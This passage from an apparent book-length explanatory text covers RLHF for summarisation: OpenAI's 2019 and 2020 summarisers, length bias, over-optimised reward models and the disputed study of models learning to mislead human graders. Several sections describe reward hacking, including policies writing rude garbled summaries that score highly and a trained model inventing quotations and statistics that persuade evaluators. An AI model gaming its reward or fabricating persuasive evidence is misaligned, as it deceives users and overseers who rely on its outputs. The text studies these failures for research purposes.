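This shortcut departs from the written instructions, which called for useful summaries that stated the important points accurately and made sense on their own. OpenAI said it had asked labelers only to ensure accuracy, which omits the requirement to state the important points. For news, inexact quotations also counted against a summary, which may have nudged labelers slightly further towards preferring copied text.

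Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured how much time copying can save when people check answers with citations, but not summaries. People took up to three times as long to verify the cited information as answers moved from direct quotation towards free rewriting. People also found the freer answers up to 200% more useful, so a preference for quick checking can work against what readers want. Ziegler and colleagues inferred the shortcut from their labelers' preferences and report no timings.

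Quality control may have missed careless labeling. Scale AI mixed in test questions on which several trusted labelers had agreed, and dropped workers who did badly on them. The test questions used summaries from the starting model, so once the policy had begun to copy, workers could tell them apart from the real questions and take care only on the test questions.

The labelers and the researchers judged summaries differently. On four-way choices between Reddit summaries, where guessing gives 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. According to the paper's main text, they agreed with the labelers 46% of the time. The appendix, however, gives 46% as the rate between pairs of labelers and only 38%, plus or minus 5 points, between a researcher and a labeler. By either figure, the reward model learned from many choices that the researchers would not have made.

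These figures are weak evidence for the shortcut in particular. The appendix sample contains only summaries from the starting model, before copying became dominant. On a separate task, choosing the happiest continuation of a story, labelers agreed slightly more with the researchers (44%) than with one another (38%).

The human-written summaries may also have lost because they were worse, and for news there is good evidence of this. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labelers closely, and the labelers still preferred lead-3. They rated its quality at 6.23 out of 7 on average, against 5.54 for the human-written summaries. Lead-3 was about 50% longer, but adjusting for length lowered its score to 5.68, still slightly ahead.

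The team then examined the 20 cases out of 143 in which lead-3 had won by at least three points. In 13 of them the human-written summary omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. This is likely because news sites often write their highlights for readers who have already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

That finding weakens the case for a shortcut on news and conflicts with the 2019 team's view that the reference summaries were accurate. The case is stronger on Reddit, where Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying methods did poorly, although they had first filtered the data for quality. One of the reference summaries in the 2019 paper reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and an attentive labeler could reasonably prefer three sentences copied from the post. Poor references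 probably explain much of the news result and some of the Reddit result.

### Whether a copied summary is faithful

The source usually still supports a sentence after it is copied into a summary. Zhang and colleagues looked for five kinds of problem in extractive summaries, and only two of them produce a claim that the source does not entail. In 3.9% of summaries, a word such as "he" or "that" referred to the wrong thing, and in 1.1%, the summary created a false link between statements.

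One example comes from an article about Mount Everest. According to the article, most climbers fail to reach the top but leave their rubbish behind, and "that's why" an Indian army team plans to go up and collect it. One system copied the sentences before and after the mention of rubbish but left out the mention itself, so its summary gave the climbers' failure as the reason for the clean-up.

A Reddit summary from the 2019 model has a similar fault. The post's writer argues that nobody yet knows what caused a mismatch in election vote counts. The writer gives a hypothetical example, introduced by "E.g.", of a machine that has to rescan some ballots and produces a tally 20 too high. The model copied the example without the "E.g.", so the summary presents "No double-counting of votes occurs" as fact.

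More often, a copied summary is accurate but leaves out something important. In another Reddit post, a viewer enjoyed the early seasons of a television series but thought that the seventh "totally eroded". The model copied four sentences from the favourable opening, including praise for a supporting character. The summary's only sign of disappointment is a hint that the best material came early. The post supports every sentence, but the summary is unfaithful by the definition used here because a reader would take the post for a recommendation.

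Copying does less harm when the opening of a text already sums it up, as in many news articles. For a story about a solar-powered plane, the model copied the first two sentences, which say that bad weather had grounded the plane in China and that an overnight stop had stretched to two and a half weeks. The human-written summary makes the same main point.

Copying whole sentences also limits how much a short summary can hold. The invented story about the Harwick bridge has sentences of 14, 19 and 16 words. The paraphrase fitted the decision, the engineer's warning and the baker's objection into 37 words, but a model that copies whole sentences can include only two of the three at that length. Ziegler and colleagues counted unsupported statements but not missing ones, so their figures don't show how often the copies left out the main point. An automatic checker that scores only whether statements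 are supported would also miss these omissions.

### Judging a model with the people who trained it

Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose choices trained it. That group's judgments cannot show whether its choices reflect what the researchers wanted, so they are not a held-out measure.

Labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written Reddit summaries 96% of the time. If they favoured copied sentences, they scored copying as quality in this final test, and a larger test with the same labelers would have repeated the error.

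The evidence for reward hacking is weaker here than in the 2017 case, where readability fell sharply as ROUGE rose. The copying model beat the starting model on the accuracy counts and ROUGE, the two measures that did not depend on the labelers. The researchers judged that the human-written summaries conveyed the message better, but they give no numbers to support this. The experiment shows that human choices can train a model to copy, but it does not show that the model's summaries got worse as it learned to do so.

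The researchers blamed the quality of their labels and suggested giving labelers a less ambiguous task, such as describing what is wrong with a summary or correcting it, instead of picking a favourite. Two people may disagree about which fault is worst and still agree that both faults are real. A labeler who must name what is missing also has to read the source. OpenAI's next summarisation project kept the comparisons but collected them in batches from labelers whom the researchers trained and monitored.

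## The 2020 OpenAI summariser and the limits of its reward model

Learning from human choices largely worked in OpenAI's second summarisation project. Labelers preferred the new models' summaries to human-written ones, and this time the researchers mostly agreed with the labelers. To test how far they could push the method, Stiennon and colleagues also trained a policy much harder on a reward of the same kind. It wrote rude, garbled summaries that the reward model scored highly.

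### Training the labelers

The 2019 summariser had learned to copy whole sentences, and its researchers suspected that labelers chose whatever was quickest to check. So Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with their labelers, writing detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room and giving regular feedback. In the 2020 LessWrong discussion *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah adds that OpenAI paid labelers a flat hourly rate, so they earned nothing extra by rushing.

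Labelers also read each summary before seeing the post and wrote down what they took it to mean, which helps expose unclear wording. Someone who already knows that Jack eats an orange and John eats an apple may not notice that "He eats an apple" doesn't say who "he" is.

The team no longer collected labels while a policy was training. It gathered comparisons in large batches, retrained the reward model on everything collected so far and then trained a new policy. This let researchers inspect the labels before a model learned from them. The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons.

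On a subset of these tasks, labelers agreed with researchers 77% (±2 points) of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% (±4 points) of the time. This closed a gap from 2019, when labelers agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with one another.

Better labels may explain only part of the improvement that followed. The new policies had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters, against 774 million in 2019, and had first learned to summarise from human-written examples. In NeurIPS's public record of the paper's reviews, *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), one reviewer asked whether the team had tested its claim that batches work better. The paper doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

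### Preferred to human-written summaries

The models summarised Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Each post came with a reference summary written by the person who posted it. In the main test, labelers preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the references 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the references, 43% of the time. For the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, the figure was about 70%.

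Reddit users vary in how well they summarise their own posts, so a model that beats them is not necessarily superhuman, as Shah notes in *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*. In one example, a 20-year-old asks for tips before a first date at the beach. The writer is "really nervous and excited" and "a bit scared" in the post, but "terrified" in their own summary. The feedback model wrote "a bit nervous and excited". It also mentioned that this was the writer's first ever date and that the pair would cycle there, both of which the supervised model left out. Stiennon and colleagues chose the example because the post is short, so it is weak evidence of how often the model did this well.

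Labelers also rated coverage, accuracy and coherence separately, and the feedback models beat the supervised ones on all three, with the largest gap on coverage. Labelers gave the larger feedback model a perfect 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries.

### A bias toward length

The feedback models also wrote longer summaries than the references. To estimate how much this helped them, the team fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices. It predicted the winner of each comparison from which systems wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. With that logarithm set to zero, as for summaries of equal length, the estimated preference for the larger feedback model over the references fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%. Length accounted for about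 a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

This correction can't distinguish padding from useful content. If a longer summary won because it included a second important fact, the regression attributes part of the win to length.

The feedback models were trained only on Reddit posts, and their summaries of news articles were much shorter than the reference highlights. Labelers rated the larger model's summaries nearly as high as the highlights. After controlling for length, they rated the model's summaries higher, according to OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*.

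The reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and a separate group of people preferred the edited version to the original 84.1% of the time. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time. When the edits shortened the summary, the figures were 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the reward model. An appendix to the paper gives 76.2% and 66.0% instead, which narrows the gap from about 14 points to about 10.

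If an editor cuts a sentence that repeats an earlier one, people will usually see an improvement, but the reward model will more often score the repetitive version higher. Training on these scores therefore rewards a policy for keeping the sentence. Here the 48-token limit restricted how much the policy could raise its score through repetition.

Researchers are still trying to remove this bias. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes it to accidental correlations in the training data. If the better answers happen to be longer, a reward model can learn to reward length itself. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) argues that earlier corrections either didn't specify the form of the bias or assumed that reward rises linearly with length. It instead uses a small separate model to fit the relation between length and reward.

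*One Bias After Another* (2026) still found rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between score and length in reward models that developers had trained to have no length bias. In one case the paper's own correction raised the correlation from 0.369 to 0.441. A correlation alone doesn't prove bias, since longer answers may be better, but these results suggest the problem is hard to remove.

The reward model was biased, but it was still a better guide to people's preferences than ROUGE. When labelers compared two summaries from the supervised models, ROUGE agreed with them about 57% of the time. For summaries from the feedback model, ROUGE's agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models still agreed with labelers 62% of the time. One NeurIPS reviewer had objected that people might like a model trained on ROUGE just as much. The published paper tests this with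 best-of-n sampling. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than selecting by the reward model, and at a much lower quality.

### Optimising the reward model too hard

The reward model was trained on a limited range of summaries, and nobody knew how far outside that range its scores would stay accurate. To find out, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of it, using a different KL penalty for each. A weaker penalty let the policy move further from the supervised model. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

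At first the summaries improved. With more optimisation, labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and then less often than before. Eventually, policies that the reward model scored higher produced summaries that labelers liked less.

The most heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model, which means that a typical summary it wrote was more than $10^{108}$ times as likely under the new policy as under the supervised model. One post's reference summary is about a 28-year-old man in San Jose who would like to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary of that post begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", continues with a complaint about damage to his long-term fitness, and ends "want change this dumbass shitty ass policy pls".

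Summaries of other posts had nearly the same ending. In *on learning to summarize*, the blogger nostalgebraist found it funny that a reward model which otherwise reflected human preferences well gave high scores to one rude phrase. Nobody has explained why that phrase scored well. The supervised model would almost never have written it, so the labelers probably never had a chance to mark it down. The summariser that Pang and colleagues trained could exploit a similar gap, because the training data for its faithfulness classifier included no very short summaries.

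The outputs still give the rough gist of their posts, but no reader would want them. This is much stronger evidence of reward hacking than the 2019 copying, because the researchers deliberately varied the amount of optimisation and the predicted score rose while fresh human judgments fell. The result applies to policies with unusually weak penalties. The main models had a stronger penalty and a later reward model, and labelers liked their summaries.

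### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

To draw such curves precisely, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of people. It had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, not just summaries. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, so a KL divergence of 25 is a distance of 5. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve given earlier, $R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$. For reinforcement learning it followed a slightly different one:

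$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The starting policy scores 0. In both formulas $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses.

To find the peak of the reinforcement-learning curve, set its slope to zero:

$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd} = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

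With the made-up constants $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$, which is a KL divergence of about 20. The gold score there is about 1.79.

| KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.79 |
| 250 | 15.81 | −1.65 |

Beyond a KL divergence of about 148, this imaginary policy is worse than the one it started from. Lowering $\beta$ only slightly, from 0.4 to 0.3, moves the peak much further out, to a KL divergence of about 106, and raises its height to 3.09. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, a larger proxy reward model lowered $\beta$ and left $\alpha$ almost unchanged, so the policy could be optimised further before it started to get worse.

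Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 draws, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable. It can't be right for very small distances because its slope is infinite at the origin.

One question from the experiments was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the answer with the highest proxy score (0.23) was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, a rambling answer about a tornado replaced it, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, the chosen answer was a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. The smooth curves appear only when the scores are averaged over many questions.

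Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the shape of the curves, one of which is noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both average zero, then an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of only 1. Such noise only slows the improvement, because a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold score.

The researchers think most of the fall in quality comes from outputs unlike any the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and optimisation will keep making answers longer after the extra length has stopped improving them. The researchers had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

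The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the experiments leave out the mistakes that human labelers make about what they want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. The gold and proxy models may also make correlated errors because they are the same kind of model.

### Later work on the curves

Wang and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that the rise and fall appears consistently across training methods and model sizes. The particular formulas have less support. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made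 it worse, so a bias toward length can't be the whole cause.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that write out a judgment before scoring. It plots gold scores against KL values but states that the plots are not a fitted scaling law, so they neither confirm nor refute the formulas for these models.

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues derived their square-root formula by treating optimisation as choosing the best of many random candidates with limited information about which is best. In their model, the gain over the starting policy can be at most

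$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the true rewards, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the bound, because the comparisons hold no more information to exploit. They therefore recommend letting $K$ grow in step with $\log(pM)$. Doubling the number of comparisons then adds only about 0.69 to the permitted divergence.

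They checked the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For 64,832 comparisons, $\log M$ is about 11. The theory is too idealised to make 11 a safe limit for a real summariser. Reinforcement learning also needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, but 250 is still far above 11.

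Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty does more than stopping training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on the gold score as early stopping. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given KL distance, though training may take longer to reach that distance. It also says that over-optimisation is unavoidable when the reward is a learned model.

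*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues for directly discouraging outputs unlike the reward model's training data, instead of limiting distance from the starting policy. Some outputs far from that policy resemble the training data, and some nearby ones don't. In experiments with this method, the gold score kept rising at distances where a KL penalty had already failed.

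Another remedy is to collect fresh labels and retrain the reward model as the policy changes, as the 2019 project did. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into $k$ rounds would raise the final gold score by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$, assuming the constants stay the same and the distances add up. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. They derived this from the fitted curve and did not test it.

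### Judged by the labelers who trained it

As in the 2019 project, the labelers who judged the summaries in the final evaluation came from the same pool as those whose choices had trained the reward model. In *on learning to summarize*, nostalgebraist compares this to testing a model on its training data. Labelers rated the supervised model, which had learned from Reddit summaries, about as highly as Reddit summaries, and they rated the feedback model, which had learned from the labelers' preferences, higher. On this view, the main result shows only that "if you train on what they like, they like the result more". The same argument applies to the news articles, since none of the competing models had learned from these labelers either.

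Stiennon and colleagues based their reply on their own judgments. They defined a good summary as one that was good by their standards, and hired labelers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. If the labelers had acquired odd tastes, as seems to have happened in 2019, their agreement with the researchers should have dropped. In the comparisons behind the main result, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, the same rate at which they agreed with one another. The team also checked that the models' summaries were not preferred merely because of length or copying. None of the four NeurIPS reviewers raised the objection, and one singled out the comparison of agreement rates as useful.

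The policies in the over-optimisation experiment were also trained on a reward model built from the labelers' choices, yet labelers rejected the worst of them, so training on people's preferences doesn't guarantee their approval. The labelers could recognise when a policy was exploiting the reward model's errors, but they couldn't be expected to recognise one that exploited their own. The researchers' checks help less with that problem, because the researchers had taught the labelers what to look for. If both groups tended to miss the same error, their agreement would still be high.

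*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the training with the openly available Pythia models and had GPT-3.5 compare their summaries with the references. Feedback training again improved the summaries, and the gains grew with model size. The versions with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. GPT-3.5 had no part in the original labeling, so the evidence of improvement doesn't depend only on the contractors' judgments, although GPT-3.5 may also rate longer summaries higher, as they did.

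## The experiment on misleading human graders and its failed replication

Labelers rejected the worst summaries from OpenAI's over-optimised 2020 policy because the faults were obvious. An error is harder to catch when the text reads well and the rater would have to search a long source to find it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that ordinary RLHF taught a model to make such errors harder for people to catch. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model on human preferences, and OpenAI used it for its 2019 and 2020 summarisers. People accepted the model's wrong answers far more often after the training, although it was no more accurate. Other researchers later read the code and found that the training differed greatly from ordinary RLHF.

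The task was to answer questions about a text, not to summarise it. But each answer came with an argument about what the text said, often with quotations, and that argument could misreport the source as a summary can. The raters were also in much the same position as someone hurriedly grading a summary of a long document.

### Three minutes per answer

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced the four options for each question to two, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct option. The model had to pick an option and argue for it.

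The policy was Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, first trained to imitate 531 example answers with arguments. PPO then trained it against one of two reward models. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two chatbots' replies. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 examples of people judging answers and arguments of the kind the policy would write.

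Thirty-five evaluators judged answers that the model gave to 250 questions before and after training. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide. Reading a full 5,000-token passage (roughly 3,700 words) in that time would require more than 1,200 words a minute, about five times a normal reading speed. Evaluators earned \$3 for a correct judgment and \$1.50 for a wrong one. They didn't know which model had written an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice.

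| Reward model used in training | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |

The model's accuracy barely changed in either case. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares two wrong answers to the same question. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so evaluators judging the trained models did about as well as chance or worse.

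Most evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's answers than on the starting model's (76% with the general reward model and 71% with the task-specific one), so a few gullible people can't explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both models. In a separate programming task, training raised the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted from 29.6% to 47.9%.

### Invented quotations

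One question was about the effect of redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both the starting model and the trained model chose the wrong answer, that publishers' funds would increase. The starting model argued in general terms that publishers could attract more submissions and earn more in fees. The trained model produced what looked like quotations from the passage, with named researchers and precise sums, such as a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. According to Wen and colleagues, it had fabricated these statistics. Even genuine figures about national economies would not have shown that publishers gained. One evaluator nevertheless agreed with the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

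In another case, about a character called Park, an evaluator accepted a wrong answer because the argument "directly states that Park's disguise was so good", but the model had invented that evidence too.

Genuine quotations could mislead too. One question was whether the Belphins in a science-fiction story were robots or an alien race. Both models wrongly chose aliens. The starting model quoted a character insisting that everybody was happy, and the evaluator noticed that this had nothing to do with robots. The trained model quoted a line about coming from beyond the stars, and the evaluator thought the answer was fully supported. A checker that only looked for the quoted words in the story would have passed this argument.

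The starting model also made up evidence, but evaluators sometimes found it irrelevant or nonsensical. The model could also contradict itself, in one case defending option A and then option B. The trained model's arguments were more consistent. Wen and colleagues don't count the invented quotations, so we can't tell from their examples whether training made such quotations more common or only more convincing.

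The experiment also included a control that rewarded the model only for choosing the correct option. This time accuracy rose, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers grew much less. On 160 of the questions, the explanations were often so unconvincing that evaluators chose "not sure". Since the control used the same training method, this suggests that the persuasive arguments came from the reward models. But the control's reward was based on the answer key, so it could not show whether the reward models had the information they needed to judge an answer.

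### Reward models without the story

On 1 December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll posted a critique, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, which grew out of an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. They had planned to build on the experiment and began by repeating it. As in the original, the training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, but each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had supplied with their code already answered "B" in 88.5% of cases.

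Chandna and colleagues found in the code that both reward models received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but no part of the story. Write $s$ for the story, $q$ for the question with its options, and $y$ for the answer with its argument. Checking an answer requires a score $r(s,q,y)$, but these models computed only $r(q,y)$. Every score would therefore stay the same if someone replaced the story with one that made the other option right.

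A grader who reads "engineer Tom Reed" without the article about the Harwick bridge has the same problem. In the QuALITY task, a reward model might still have learned that some kinds of answers are more often correct. Using the most popular wrong answer as the alternative would have made guessing this way harder. Real and invented quotations would get similar scores if they sounded equally good.

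The policy had only a little more information. During training, the code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can take in 4,096 tokens, so its limit required some cutting, but much less than this. Chandna and colleagues gave the full and shortened stories to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked whether the shortened version still had enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in about 86% to 88% of cases.

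With so little information, the policy could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it anyway. The policy therefore lost no reward by always answering "B", and it could still raise its score by writing a better argument for that answer. By the critics' figures, accuracy with the general reward model was about 52% before training and 50% after, where guessing between two options would give 50%.

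This matters because Wen and colleagues had presented their method as standard practice, in contrast to experiments in which researchers deliberately use rewards or prompts that lead a model to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues are almost right to say that the original paper never mentions the missing stories. A table in its appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it. A reader could easily take both entries as shorthand.

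### The rerun with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, making three changes:

- They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model.
- They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters that can read up to 128,000 tokens.
- They changed the prompts, so that the policy reasoned before choosing an answer instead of choosing first and justifying the choice afterwards. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions.

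Reward and accuracy now rose together, with accuracy increasing from 49% to 72%. This result, the opposite of the original, shows that training against a learned reward model does not always teach a policy to argue for wrong answers. When the policy could find the right answer and the reward model could check it, the policy could earn reward by answering correctly.

To find out which change had mattered, the critics removed and shortened the stories again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy dropped to little better than chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. But the reward hacking did not return. This contradicts Chandna and colleagues' claim that the hacking in the original simulation was "entirely due" to the missing and shortened stories. The newer model, the new prompts or both must have made a difference, but the critics did not test them separately.

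One of the prompt changes added a description of an automatic check that marked each quotation as verified if its exact words appeared in the story. It also added an instruction to the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. With those marks, a reward model could penalise an invented quotation without seeing the story. If the marks stayed in place when the critics restored the cuts, they may explain why the hacking did not come back. The check would not have caught the line about coming from beyond the stars, because that line was in the story.

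The result also depends on what counts as hacking. In this test, Chandna and colleagues required accuracy to fall while the reward rose. That requirement is a poor fit for a model that is already guessing. If the reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, the policy was still learning to score better without answering better.

The rerun was small. The critics had an academic computing budget, and each run with full stories used eight high-end graphics processors for about three days. They did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, though that model was not given the story either. They also did not repeat the human study, so they have no data on how often people would accept wrong answers from the newly trained model.

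The evaluators' mistakes in the original study therefore still need explaining. Those evaluators had the passage, and they accepted up to 70% of the trained model's wrong answers. The faults in the code help explain why the model learned to be persuasive rather than accurate, but they don't show that people weren't persuaded. They do undermine the claim that ordinary training has this effect, and probably the estimate of the effect's size. The experiment is better evidence about a narrower case, in which a model learns from a grader with no access to the source and people who do have access then miss its errors.

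### Whether the missing story was realistic

The first author, Jiaxin Wen, told Chandna and colleagues that the human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. The team also defended the limits as part of the design, arguing that real graders with little time cannot read a long text to check every answer.

This is a fair description of much human grading, but it doesn't fully justify the experiment. The earlier judges had help that the reward models lacked, including a tool that checked quotations against the story and, in some versions, a second debater arguing the other side. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study could at least look up a suspicious claim in the passage. A grader's lack of time also doesn't justify hiding nine-tenths of the story from the model that answers the question.

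Two experiments that don't rely on this code are consistent with the original claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of its responses, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the trained model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

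*RLHS* (2025) reports a study with people in a similar marketplace setting. Users were slightly more satisfied at first with a model trained on immediate feedback than with one trained on feedback that took later outcomes into account, but that satisfaction fell sharply once they learned the outcomes ($p = 4 \times 10^{-9}$). The summarisation equivalent would be to have raters score a summary, read the source properly and then score the summary again. Both experiments found that training on quick approval can make a model more pleasing and less reliable, though neither measured faithfulness to a text.

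### Confident wording hides errors

Raters can miss unsupported statements even when they have the source. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether the wording of an output affects how many errors people find. Models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions from specifications, and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions told them to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves as experts.

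An inconsistency error here means the output misrepresents information in the request, which for a summary includes the article. A factual error is a false statement about the world. The table excludes outputs where the model refused to answer.

| Instruction on tone | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, experts | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
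| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, crowdworkers reported fewer errors while the experts found more. The experts found inconsistency errors at more than seven times the crowdworkers' rate in assertive outputs, but at less than twice their rate in cautious ones.

The experts checked only 300 outputs for each type of error, spread over five kinds of instruction (the other two varied how complex the language was). That is about 60 outputs per instruction, so their 19.3% is around 11 outputs, and the rise from 15.2% could easily be chance. The gap between experts and crowdworkers on assertive text is much too large to be chance. The experts were also the researchers who had proposed that tone would matter, and they describe their labels as not strictly unbiased.

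Inattention is a poor explanation for the missed errors. In the first part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a normal output with one written for a different request, and crowdworkers rated the mismatched output lower more than 97% of the time. They also marked it down for factual errors, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence how they judge each fault, which would benefit a fluent, confident summary.

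When people were asked for a single overall score, they gave little weight to errors of fact and consistency. A model's refusal to answer lowered the score most. A reward model trained on such scores would learn little about faithfulness, even if the raters had noticed every error.

Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that confident wording caused the higher scores, since better answers may deserve more confidence. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

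### Errors in stories short enough to read

The evaluators in the QuALITY experiment had limited time, which could explain their mistakes. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) used 32 amateur stories from Reddit that people could read in full, most of them under a page long. Language models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 wrote 96 summaries of these stories, averaging 139 words.

The share of summaries rated faithful depended heavily on who rated them. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated 97% of them faithful, compared with 64% for freelancers hired through Upwork and 45% for the researchers. If a developer had trained a reward model on the Mechanical Turk ratings, the training data would have included almost no summaries labeled unfaithful.

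The team then tried three ways of judging the summaries more carefully. In the first, three Upwork workers judged every sentence and explained any error they found. In the second, three of the researchers judged whole summaries and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. Before the discussion, they were unanimous on only 46% of the summaries. In the third, GPT-4 listed possible errors and new workers decided whether each one was real.

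No method found every unfaithful summary. The researchers caught 19 that the sentence-by-sentence workers had passed, but missed 11 that those workers had caught. After merging the results and removing false alarms from the GPT-4 method, they counted 60 unfaithful summaries out of 96, so 37.5% were faithful. The sentence-by-sentence method had found 35 of the 60, which had put the faithful share at 63.5%.

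Many of the missed errors are simple once someone points them out. In one story, a man tells a woman that he is devoted to his husband, and the husband then calls her a "Karen". The summary attributes the insult to the first man. In another story, the narrator throws tracking devices out of a car window, but in the summary she forces her companion to do it. Only the GPT-4 method caught the mistake about the husband. Human graders would usually not give a summariser a lower score for getting such details wrong.

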